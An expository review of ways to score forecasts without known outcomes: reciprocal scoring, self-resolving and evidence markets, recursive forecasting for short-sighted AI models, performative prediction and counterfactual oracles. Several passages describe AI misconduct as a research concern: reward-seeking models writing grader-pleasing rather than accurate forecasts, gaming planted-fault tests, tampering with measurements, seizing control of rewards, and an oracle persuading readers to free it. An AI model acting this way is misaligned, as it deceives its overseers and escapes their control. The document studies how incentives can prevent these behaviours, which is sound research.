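Peer prediction usually compares similarly informed forecasters, so a shared mistake can score as well as a correct answer. A sponsor can instead pick a reference forecaster who probably knows more, and use that forecaster's report in place of the missing outcome. The reference could be a panel with an excellent record, or someone who forecasts later with more evidence.

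### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed that the sponsor recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two panels that cannot communicate. Each forecaster's pay depends on how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. The sponsor can score forecasts without knowing the outcome, so the method can cover events in 2100 or the effects of policies that no government adopted. The intuition, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if each panel expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

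Other answers can also be stable. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the modelling whatever happens, the only equilibrium is 500 million. The method therefore relies on some forecasters working hard regardless of the incentive.

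As with peer prediction, forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence that others may not have seen. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This only partly solves the problem, because whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

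In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 online workers. The workers forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity they gave a central estimate and four other points of a probability distribution. Everyone received $5. In two groups, the five best forecasters would win $100 each. One group was judged on how close its forecasts were to the real outcomes, and the other on how close they were to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to randomly chosen people. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors, and zero is the control group's mean.

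| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, all five points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both scored groups did better than the control group. Their central estimates were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), but the group scored against outcomes gave somewhat better full distributions (p = 0.03).

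Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, objects that the workers were predicting people they had good reason to think were better forecasters, so this was not really a test of two groups predicting each other. The instructions even told the workers that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment is good evidence for scoring ordinary forecasters against a better panel that has its own reason to be accurate, but much weaker evidence for letting two equally skilled panels score each other on a question that nobody can settle.

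A second study did use two such panels, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The panels worked separately for two weeks but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined forecasts implied that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

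The forecasts of total deaths can be checked directly, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. Two outcomes from one pandemic are too few to show that the forecasters were unskilled, but they do show that two separate teams can agree closely and still share a large error.

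After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Their most common reason was that they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where it might be wrong.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of human extinction and other catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute used it that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters gave their own probabilities for events as late as 2100 and also predicted other participants' answers. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert 6%. With a gap this large, who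 scores well depends largely on which group is used as the reference, and the scores cannot show which group is right. Asking for participants' own probabilities separately from their predictions of others' answers lets them state an unusual belief without losing points, but it gives them no reward for stating that belief honestly.

### A reference who has seen the forecast

A forecaster scored against a better-informed reference can still expect a better score from misreporting than from honesty. Suppose everyone initially thinks a drug is 50% likely to work. Ann has weak favourable evidence, which raises her probability to 60%. Bob and Carol will each see a different small study, and each study has a 70% chance of pointing in the right direction.

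If the sponsor scores Ann against a forecaster who has seen both studies but not her evidence, she expects that forecaster to report 0.53 on average. She then does best to report 0.53 instead of 0.6, even though that forecaster has more information than she does. The same problem can arise under reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues avoid it in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters start with no opinion about the answer.

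The remedy is to let the reference see Ann's forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, which appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2025, proposed a market that does this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
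3. The final forecast, r, becomes the reference.
4. The last k traders, including the final one, receive a flat fee.
5. Each earlier trader receives a payment for improving on the previous forecast.

A trader who changed the forecast from q₀ to q receives

r · ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the change in the negative cross-entropy between the trader's forecast and the final one. It equals the average payment if the sponsor drew an outcome that was "yes" with probability r and applied the logarithmic score. To pay about 20 traders this way and five flat fees, the sponsor sets α at 1/25, or 4%. Traders do not know when the market will stop, so nobody can be sure of being among the last five.

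Carol's final forecast can replace the outcome because, if Carol is honest and knows everything Ann knows and more, Ann must expect that forecast to average 0.6, the same as her own. It may end up higher or lower, but if Ann expected a different average, she could predict how further evidence would change her mind, and should have changed it already. Ann's expected payment depends only on this average. If she reports 0.6, she expects 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020, the same as if the sponsor used the true outcome.

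### An example with three traders

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol trade in that order, the market stops after Carol, and only Carol receives a flat fee. If both studies are favourable and everyone is honest, the forecasts are 0.60, 0.78 and 0.89. Ann earns 0.138 and Bob earns 0.167. If Carol's study is unfavourable, her forecast falls back to 0.60, so Ann earns 0.020 and Bob loses 0.079. Bob was honest but had bad luck, which he could also have had if the sponsor had used the true outcome.

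This market has too few traders to keep Ann honest. Suppose traders in her position sometimes have evidence strong enough to justify a forecast of 0.8. If she reports 0.8, Bob and Carol will assume she has such evidence. The table shows how this changes Carol's forecast.

| Bob's and Carol's studies | Probability, given Ann's real evidence | Carol's forecast if Ann reports 0.6 | Carol's forecast if Ann reports 0.8 |
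|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 33% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| One of each | 42% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Both unfavourable | 25% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.76 |

If she exaggerates, Ann expects to earn 0.134 instead of 0.020. If the sponsor used the true outcome instead of the reference, she would expect to lose 0.084. Exaggerating helps her because it pulls the reference towards her own report, and because the formula rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on a cautious one.

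More evidence after Ann's report weakens her influence. With nine later traders, each with a study like Bob's, reporting 0.8 earns her less than honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the amount by which a trader can expect to shift a reference with k further pieces of evidence is at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the smallest probability of any possible piece of evidence, whether the truth is "yes" or "no". δ measures how well the least informative evidence distinguishes the two answers. For the studies in the example, 1 − δ is 0.92, so each additional trader reduces the limit by about 8%.

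With enough later traders, honesty is strictly the best strategy for a trader who expects the others to be honest. The number needed depends on how similar two pieces of evidence can be. If Ann is equally likely to have strong or weak evidence, the general theorem requires 71 later traders, although nine are enough to defeat this particular lie. When pieces of evidence can differ only slightly, a tiny exaggeration is harder to rule out. If the sponsor doesn't know how small those differences can be, it can guarantee only approximate honesty, meaning that no trader can gain more than some small amount by lying.

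The proofs assume that traders are risk-neutral, share a common prior and can work out each other's evidence from the forecasts. They also assume that no trader's evidence is arbitrarily weak and that all the evidence is independent given the true answer. Copies of one language model would probably violate the independence assumption, so even a hundred more of them might not correct Ann's report.

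Srinivasan and colleagues point out that traders who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because nobody improves on the previous forecast, but this doesn't apply to the first trader. If every trader reports 0.99 whatever the evidence, the first earns 0.64 for moving the forecast from 0.5, and no later trader can gain by deviating. The payments for successive changes add up to the payment for a single move from the opening forecast to the last scored one. If the market opens at 0.5, the sponsor therefore never owes more than 0.69 plus the flat fees, but a group of copies that shares its earnings can collect almost the maximum by agreeing on near-certainty.

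### Experiments with self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, but others had tried simpler versions. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, used a market that pays out at its closing price. They expected people to take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing all traders can be sure they share.

Six participants traded in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned three of them to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Participants in both markets traded on the probability of drawing a black ball from the same virtual urn, and they learned the colour of a randomly drawn ball every minute. The ordinary market paid according to the true share of black balls. Every market closed at an unannounced moment one to two minutes after the fifth draw, so that nobody could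 profit by placing a large bet at the last second.

The average squared error of the final prices was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Almost all of the difference comes from the ninth round, when the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

With so few markets, the experiment shows only that self-resolution can work. The instructions may also have helped, because they described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. Two of the six participants could not clearly explain how the markets differed, but one who could said there seemed to be nothing to do but follow the evidence. No participant had a reason to push the price in a particular direction, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recommended testing manipulation next.

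*Self-resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), a much larger follow-up, again found practically the same accuracy in both kinds of market. Lehmann notes that few participants passed the comprehension check, and many may therefore not have known that the markets differed. *Second-generation prediction markets for information aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market in an earlier experiment with 78 people. According to Lehmann, all three were slightly less accurate, and none beat chance on yes/no questions. The participants may have had little knowledge for any market to aggregate.

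### Traders who want a particular answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024), a blog post, argues that a market that pays out at its own price is easy to manipulate. In an ordinary market, someone who corrects a false price profits when the truth comes out. If it never does, the profit depends on where other people push the price.

According to the post, the design by Srinivasan and colleagues is an important improvement because a manipulator can't arrange to report last. If M of the N traders push in one direction, one of them makes the final report about M/N of the time. With 20 manipulators among 100 traders, that is 20%.

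This estimate is too optimistic. Even when an honest trader reports last, the manipulators' earlier reports may have misled that trader, as Ann misled Carol. AI agents also make it easy to increase M, unless the sponsor can tell when one person controls many accounts. But the most serious problem is how the remaining traders respond.

Suppose that 20% of traders always report 1, and that the others believe 0.3, have nothing left to learn and care only about their scores. A trader's best report is the final report they expect on average. If the others report 0.3, the best report is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. But the others can make the same calculation, which raises the best report to 0.55, then to 0.64, and so on towards 1, the only stable value. The same happens with any share of manipulators above zero, so the M/N estimate requires the remaining traders to be honest even when honesty costs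 them money.

### A small chance of the truth

Bayesian Investor considers it reasonable to assume that traders are honest if there is even a very small chance that the true outcome will settle the market. Lehmann makes a similar point about proper scoring rules. This reasoning holds for the audit lottery, where unchecked forecasts earn nothing, but not for a market that the final forecast settles whenever the true outcome is unavailable.

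Let ε be the probability that the true outcome settles the market, m the share of manipulators who always report 1, and p the belief of everyone else. If the other traders all make the same calculation and ignore their own influence on later reports, their best report is

x = [εp + (1 − ε)m] / [ε + (1 − ε)m].

Without manipulators, x equals p however small ε is, so even a small chance of being scored against the truth rules out every other number traders could have settled on. But the incentive to move towards the truth is weak. With ε at 2%, a trader who believes 0.3 but expects everyone else to report 0.5 does best to report 0.496. Traders reach 0.3 only if they expect the others to reason through many such steps.

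With manipulators, the result depends on whether ε is large compared with m. The table gives the best report for a trader who believes the probability is 0.3.

| How the market pays | No manipulators | 5% manipulators | 20% manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final forecast only | any number the others report | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True outcome 2% of the time, otherwise final forecast | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
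| The same, with payments based on the truth multiplied by 50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| True outcome 2% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A small chance that the truth will be revealed therefore keeps traders honest only if almost no one is trying to manipulate the market. Multiplying the payments based on the truth by 1/ε helps a lot, but random checks alone work better. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in peer grading, where paying for agreement on unchecked essays could make more checks necessary. As with the truth serum, the final forecast is useful mainly for making early payments, which the sponsor should keep small compared with the later payments based on the truth.

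There is little experimental evidence on such combinations. Lehmann describes a 2020 study in which Mandal and colleagues mixed a proper score with Correlated Agreement and proposed the mixture for long-term forecasting. In every group, the participants' average error was larger than random guessing would have produced, so we can't tell from the study whether the mixture works.

Some questions would not motivate forecasters even if they were certain to be resolved. For example, a trader who expects AI to destroy humanity cannot collect a payment afterwards. Bayesian Investor argues that a self-resolving market could still reward early forecasts if evidence about the danger builds up gradually, because later traders would know more than earlier ones. Such a market would underestimate scenarios in which the catastrophe comes without warning. If nobody expects later traders to know more, scoring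 against them serves no purpose. Likewise, a sponsor has no reason to score a single model against its own later forecasts unless those are expected to be better informed.

### Letting evidence settle the question

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market with the evidence that traders submit. Its main example is a market to predict which language model is best at a certain task. Traders can report probabilities, submit test questions with answers, or both. When the market has collected a set number of questions, the sponsor calculates the share that each model answers correctly, then draws the winner at random. Each model's chance of winning is proportional to e^(share/τ), where τ controls how random the draw is.

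For example, suppose there are 100 questions and τ is 0.1. If model A answers 70 correctly and model B answers 60, A has a 73% chance of winning. If a trader who has bet on B withholds a question that only A can answer, and someone else replaces it with one that both can answer, B gets 61 right and A's chance falls to 71%. Because one question makes so little difference, Hossain and colleagues can prove that submitting all their evidence and reporting their true beliefs is approximately a dominant strategy for traders. This guarantee is stronger than the equilibrium in Srinivasan and colleagues' market, but an AI agent that supplied a third of the questions could have far more influence than this trader.

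The proof allows for traders who withhold evidence but doesn't cover those who invent it. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model to verify submissions and letting traders stake money on disputing its decisions. Traders' probabilities are also forecasts of the result of the draw, which may not match the truth. A market on colds could collect trial results and surveys long before 2040, but traders would be forecasting what that evidence would show, and it could favour a remedy that later fails.

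## Recursive forecasting: scoring a model against its own next forecast

Random checks reduce the work of finding answers, but a sponsor who randomly picks two of a hundred questions about 2040 to check must still wait until 2040 for both answers. A forecaster that cares only about rewards it receives within a month therefore has no reason to answer any of the hundred accurately. Multiplying the reward on the checked questions by 50 doesn't help, because the forecaster gives no weight to a reward that late.

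Training may make AI systems short-sighted in this way. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. One type, the reward-seeker, wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that many such aims don't extend years ahead, because only an action's fairly immediate consequences ever affected its success in training. It is uncertain whether future systems will have these aims.

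In *Recursive forecasting*, a Redwood Research post from April 2026, Arun imagines what would follow if they did. In 2032, a model called Requiem forecasts the next month better than the best human forecasters. Asked in August about the November election, it gives an unusually polished answer, but events soon contradict its reasoning, even on points it should have been able to predict. In training, developers could use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. For questions that took longer to resolve, another model graded the answers immediately, so Requiem learned to write long-range forecasts that look good.

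Some developers already reward forecasts before the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecaster on the judged quality of its reasoning. One of its benchmarks uses questions that resolve the next day, so success on it doesn't show that well-graded reasoning produces accurate forecasts over several years.

### A chain from August to November

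Arun's remedy, which he credits mostly to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, is to replace one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. Each month the model predicts its own forecast for the next month, and it receives its reward when that forecast arrives. Only the last forecast is scored against the election result.

Suppose that in August the model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning. It expects the September polls to move this to 70% or 50%, with equal probability. The table shows the rewards if the polls are good, October brings bad news, and the candidate wins anyway.

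| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | Scored against | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 7 October | The election result | 0.55 | 1 | 0.80 |

In August the model's expected reward for reporting 0.60 is 0.99, because its next forecast will be 0.1 away in either case. If it reports 0.80 instead, the next forecast will be 0.1 or 0.3 away, and the expected reward falls to 0.95. The loss of 0.04 is the same as it would be if the sponsor scored the August forecast against the election, but it affects the model's reward within a month. Luck also matters less, because an honest August forecast earns 0.99 in either case, whereas it would earn either 0.84 or 0.64 if scored against the election.

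Hanson's buyers of forty-year bonds rely on a similar chain, since each expects to sell to the next. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *higher order forecasts*, a reader suggests the same kind of chain for human forecasters, who would predict each year what the next year's forecast about 2050 will be.

### Working backwards from the election

The argument that honesty is optimal works backward from the last forecast. In October the model's reward depends on the election result, so a strictly proper scoring rule makes its true belief the best report. September's forecast is scored against October's, which the model can expect to be honest. Its best report in September is therefore the average of the forecasts it might give in October, and for a rational forecaster this average equals its present belief. The same reasoning applies in August.

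Arun argues that the model should not be able to plan around a mistake it expects to make later, because if the August model can foresee the mistake, the October model should be able to see it too, and will lose reward by making it. This assumes that the later model is at least as good at spotting errors. It will usually know more, since it has seen more news and polls, and developers may have improved it.

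In the self-resolving market, Ann could gain by exaggerating because later traders had to guess her evidence from her report. Here the later forecaster can look at the August evidence directly, so it has less reason to follow an exaggerated forecast.

The argument works only if the model is short-sighted. Suppose that in October it gives equal weight to the rewards for its September forecast and its new one. Its probability is now 0.55, but it reported 0.70 in September, so its best report is halfway between them, at 0.625. A model that maximises the total reward over the chain will react too little to news. Developers therefore have to reward each link separately, and the model must give no weight to the rewards for earlier links.

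The model must also care about reward. Arun notes that the method wouldn't help with a short-sighted model that wants to please its user. The argument also assumes that forecasts don't affect the election, a problem discussed in the next section.

### The parallel with temporal-difference learning

The chain closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training a system to predict. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises his predictions for days like Monday straight away, without waiting for Saturday. The rule is

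V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimate in the current situation and V(s′) is the estimate in the next one. α sets the size of the correction, r is any reward received in between, and γ is the weight on future reward. In the election example, r is 0 until the result and γ is 1. With α at 0.1, the September forecast of 0.70 moves the August estimate from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. The rule changes only the earlier estimate, so it creates no incentive to keep the later estimate close to the earlier one.

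Sutton proved that the method converges in important special cases, and argued that in most real prediction problems it gives more accurate predictions than waiting for the outcome and needs less computation. These results are about a learner that has no aims of its own and sees many similar sequences. Arun's proposal is mainly about incentives. Under it, a model that can already forecast well and understands how it will be rewarded might give good long-range forecasts before any training on the chain.

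If the model does need training, the delay is still a problem, because only the last link in a chain is scored against the actual outcome. If every chain ends in 2040, the links scored in 2027 can teach the model to predict its own later forecasts but not to predict the world. Developers would have to train on chains that end sooner and hope that the skill carries over.

### Biases that build up along the chain

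Arun's main worry about accuracy is a bias that every link shares. He considers a model that, like the optimistic forecaster in the first section, gains a bonus of β times its report. Under the Brier reward, its best report is therefore β/2 above q, the forecast that it expects to give next, so each link adds the same amount. If β is 0.04 and the model's true belief stays at 0.60, it reports 0.62 in October, 0.64 in September and 0.66 in August. Under the logarithmic score, the best report p satisfies

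p − q = βp(1 − p).

When p is small, each link multiplies the forecast by roughly 1 + β, so the bias grows exponentially.

For the same β, the logarithmic score distorts the forecast less than the Brier reward does, even though its growth is exponential rather than linear. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, each link adds at most β/4 under the logarithmic score, compared with β/2 under the Brier reward, and the growth slows as p approaches 1. For the question about colds, monthly links over fourteen years would make a chain of 168. If β is only 0.002 and no news arrives, a true belief of 7% becomes a first report of about 24% under the Brier reward and 9.5% under the logarithmic score.

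Arun expects training to correct this kind of bias quickly, because it produces an error at every link. In the election example, the forecasts fall by 0.02 a month on average for no reason. If news typically moves a forecast by 0.1 in either direction, about 100 similar questions are enough for the average fall to reach two standard errors. An ordinary misconception is harder to find, because if a model wrongly forecasts 0.70 from August to October, its forecasts will match at every link until the election.

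There is some evidence that models' forecasts drift predictably. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models' stated beliefs changed as they reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. In 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, the models tended to move further towards the side they already favoured, which a rational forecaster would not do. On forecasting questions the effect averaged 0.037, so a belief of 0.9 moved about 0.03 further upwards at each step than a belief of 0.1.

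A reward-seeking model that expected such a drift would get the most reward by including it in its forecast, and the error would then build up along the chain. But He and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, whose beliefs changed through reasoning alone, without a month of news. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same measure to models that received new results as they searched for the best experimental conditions, and found no such entrenchment.

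### A sound outcome and a believable promise

Without a final outcome, a model could score well by repeating any number. If there is a final outcome but it is flawed, the chain passes the flaw back to the first forecast. In one of Arun's examples, developers ask which method of detecting misaligned AI will work best, and plan to settle the question using test models with planted faults. The model then scores best by recommending the method that will succeed on the test models, even if that method would miss real misalignment. Forecasters had the same incentive to predict Van Nostrand's verdicts, whether or not they were right.

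The problem is worse when the event could change who controls the rewards. If the question is whether AI systems will seize power, the last forecaster may expect those systems to do the scoring if they win. Stopping the chain just before the event doesn't solve this, because the last reward might still arrive afterwards. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any takeover, including early warning signs such as safety controls starting to fail.

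The model also has to believe the scoring will happen. If it thinks it is only being tested, it may go back to writing whatever would impress an immediate grader. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their promises to AI systems. He adds that the method might work almost as well if the model expected a reward only some of the time.

Chains can therefore be combined with random checks. At $8 each, the cost of FutureSearch's answer, 168 monthly forecasts on one question would cost $1,344. A sponsor could instead collect the first forecast on every question, continue the chain for a random 2% of them, and multiply the first reward on those by 50. The average cost would be about $35 a question. The multiplier would then affect even a short-sighted model, because the reward arrives within a month.

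Redwood Research also suggests rewarding an AI's other work according to a chained forecast of its long-term results. It warns that this could make the AI easier for outsiders to manipulate by promising distant rewards, and that these incentives probably shouldn't make up most of the AI's total incentives. Arun is more cautious and expects the forecasts to become much less reliable if developers train another system to improve them, since that system could learn to tamper with the final measurement.

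### Experiments so far

Recursive forecasting is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of it as of early December 2026. In the closest training experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small language models on 512 unresolved Polymarket questions and rewarded them for coming close to the current market price instead of the outcome. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. A model can therefore learn from another forecast before the outcome is known, but the result doesn't establish that the model became better at predicting events, because it was also evaluated against market prices.

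Developers can avoid the wait by training on backtests, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) does with a 32-billion-parameter model and the logarithmic score. But these forecasts can cover at most the period from the end of the model's original training data to the present. Paleka and colleagues point out that such training does not properly simulate forecasting further into the future, even when developers sort the questions by date.

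A direct test would need a model that forecasts the same events repeatedly as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable environment. It replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day, and AI agents can revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they like. The experiment scored all the agents on the real outcomes, so it did not test a chain. But in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, until the researchers added instructions encouraging updates. In a chain, a model that did this would earn the maximum reward on every link except the last, whatever its first forecast was.

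Researchers could use the same environment to test whether recursive forecasting works. They could tell one group of agents that each of their forecasts will be scored against their next one, tell another that a grader will judge their reasoning immediately, and compare both groups' first forecasts with what happened three months later. The result would be most informative for models that independent tests had shown to be short-sighted reward-seekers, since a model that tries to be accurate anyway would do well in either group.

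## Forecasts that change the outcome: scoring only unread answers

Recursive forecasting, like most of the methods described so far, assumes that forecasting an event doesn't change it. This is often false, because people ask for forecasts to act on them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change what they predict, which may make them wrong or make them come true.

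### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody reads a forecast about it. If depositors read a forecast above 50%, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of 50% or less doesn't alarm them and leaves the chance at 5%. The table shows the expected Brier reward for several published forecasts, both for this bank and for a weaker one that starts with a 20% chance of failing.

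| Published forecast | Sound bank: chance of failure | Sound bank: expected reward | Weaker bank: chance of failure | Weaker bank: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.953 | 20% | 0.818 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.930 | 20% | 0.840 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.910 | 90% | 0.910 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 0.900 | 90% | 0.900 |

For the sound bank, the best report is 5%. But a forecast of 90% scores only 0.04 worse, because the panic makes it accurate. A forecaster with even a small interest in the bank's failure would therefore publish the 90% forecast.

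For the weaker bank, the score itself rewards causing the run, because accurate forecasts score highest when the outcome is nearly certain and a panic makes failure easier to predict. The same is true of any bank whose initial risk is between 10% and 50%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the most extreme version of this worry, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

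Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur, so every forecast that officials use to make this decision is wrong. A forecast of 50% earns the highest Brier reward, even though the outcome that follows is certain.

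### What proper scores reward

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. In their own bank example, a forecast of p produces a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. None of these forecasts maximises the Brier reward. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 0.91, but a forecast of 100% produces a run 94.6% of the time and earns 0.946. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting 100%, which makes a run likely and overstates its probability.

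Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the public's reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, then under mild conditions the best report almost never matches the resulting probability, unless the report is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The error is small when forecasts have little influence. For a yes/no question under the Brier reward, it is at most L × |r − 0.5|, where r is the report and L is the most that the true probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. If L is 0.2, a report of 0.9 is wrong by at most 0.08.

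For yes/no questions, other scoring rules can make the error as small as the sponsor likes, but the stakes then vary absurdly with the probability. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more answers.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examined whether audits could help. An audit here means an investigation into whether the forecaster misreported, with a fine if it did. In one of Chan's models, an event with initial probability p happens with probability αr + (1 − α)p after a report of r. If the expected fine is (k/2)(r − p)², the best report under the Brier reward is

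r = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

provided that the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a forecaster who starts from 0.7 reports 0.767 without audits, 0.725 if k is 2 and 0.709 if k is 8. Larger fines reduce the distortion but never remove it, and Chan proves the same for every strictly proper scoring rule unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Replacing the score with a fixed payment does remove it, because the report then affects only the fine. But the auditor must be able to tell when the report differs from p, and Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

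### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in AI safety, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring such a system only on answers that nobody reads:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and with a small probability ε the system hides it from everyone.
2. If the answer is hidden, events run their course. An automatic process then scores the answer with a strictly proper scoring rule.
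3. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero and its task ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The expected reward for reporting r is therefore

ε × E[S(r, y), given that nobody reads r].

An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so the usual proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected score applies, and the best report is the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. For the sound bank, this probability is 5%. Reporting it scores 0.953 on average when the answer is unread, while reporting 90% scores only 0.23. For the weaker bank, reporting 20% scores 0.84 and reporting 90% scores 0.35, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing a run.

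Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about a highly intelligent oracle that could persuade its readers to release it from human control. Under their design, persuading readers doesn't increase the oracle's reward, because the reward is already fixed when people read the answer. The design requires an automatic scorer that the oracle can't tamper with, and an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current answer.

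A strategic forecaster that also wants the bank to fail still has a reason to lie, since people read most of its answers. If ε is 1%, reporting a 90% chance that the sound bank will fail lowers the forecaster's expected reward by only 0.007. Inverse-probability weighting raises this loss to 0.72, compared with a loss of 0.04 when the sponsor scores published forecasts.

Hiding answers has a drawback that an audit lottery avoids, because the sponsor can't use the answers it scores. The sponsor must draw which answers to score before anyone reads them, whereas in an audit lottery it can use every forecast and choose afterwards which to check. A hidden forecast about colds in 2040 would have to stay hidden until 2040.

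The sponsor also can't ask another oracle the same question after hiding an answer. If the first oracle expects this, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. This is a serious problem when anyone can buy a similar forecast for $8, because hiding one copy's answer changes little if depositors can ask another copy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. The sponsor can then read every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how accurate that model is.

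### When the unread world is the wrong one

People want a warning to predict what would happen if there were no forecast. If an oracle predicts that a dam will probably burst unless someone acts, the warning succeeds when engineers repair the dam and the predicted burst does not happen.

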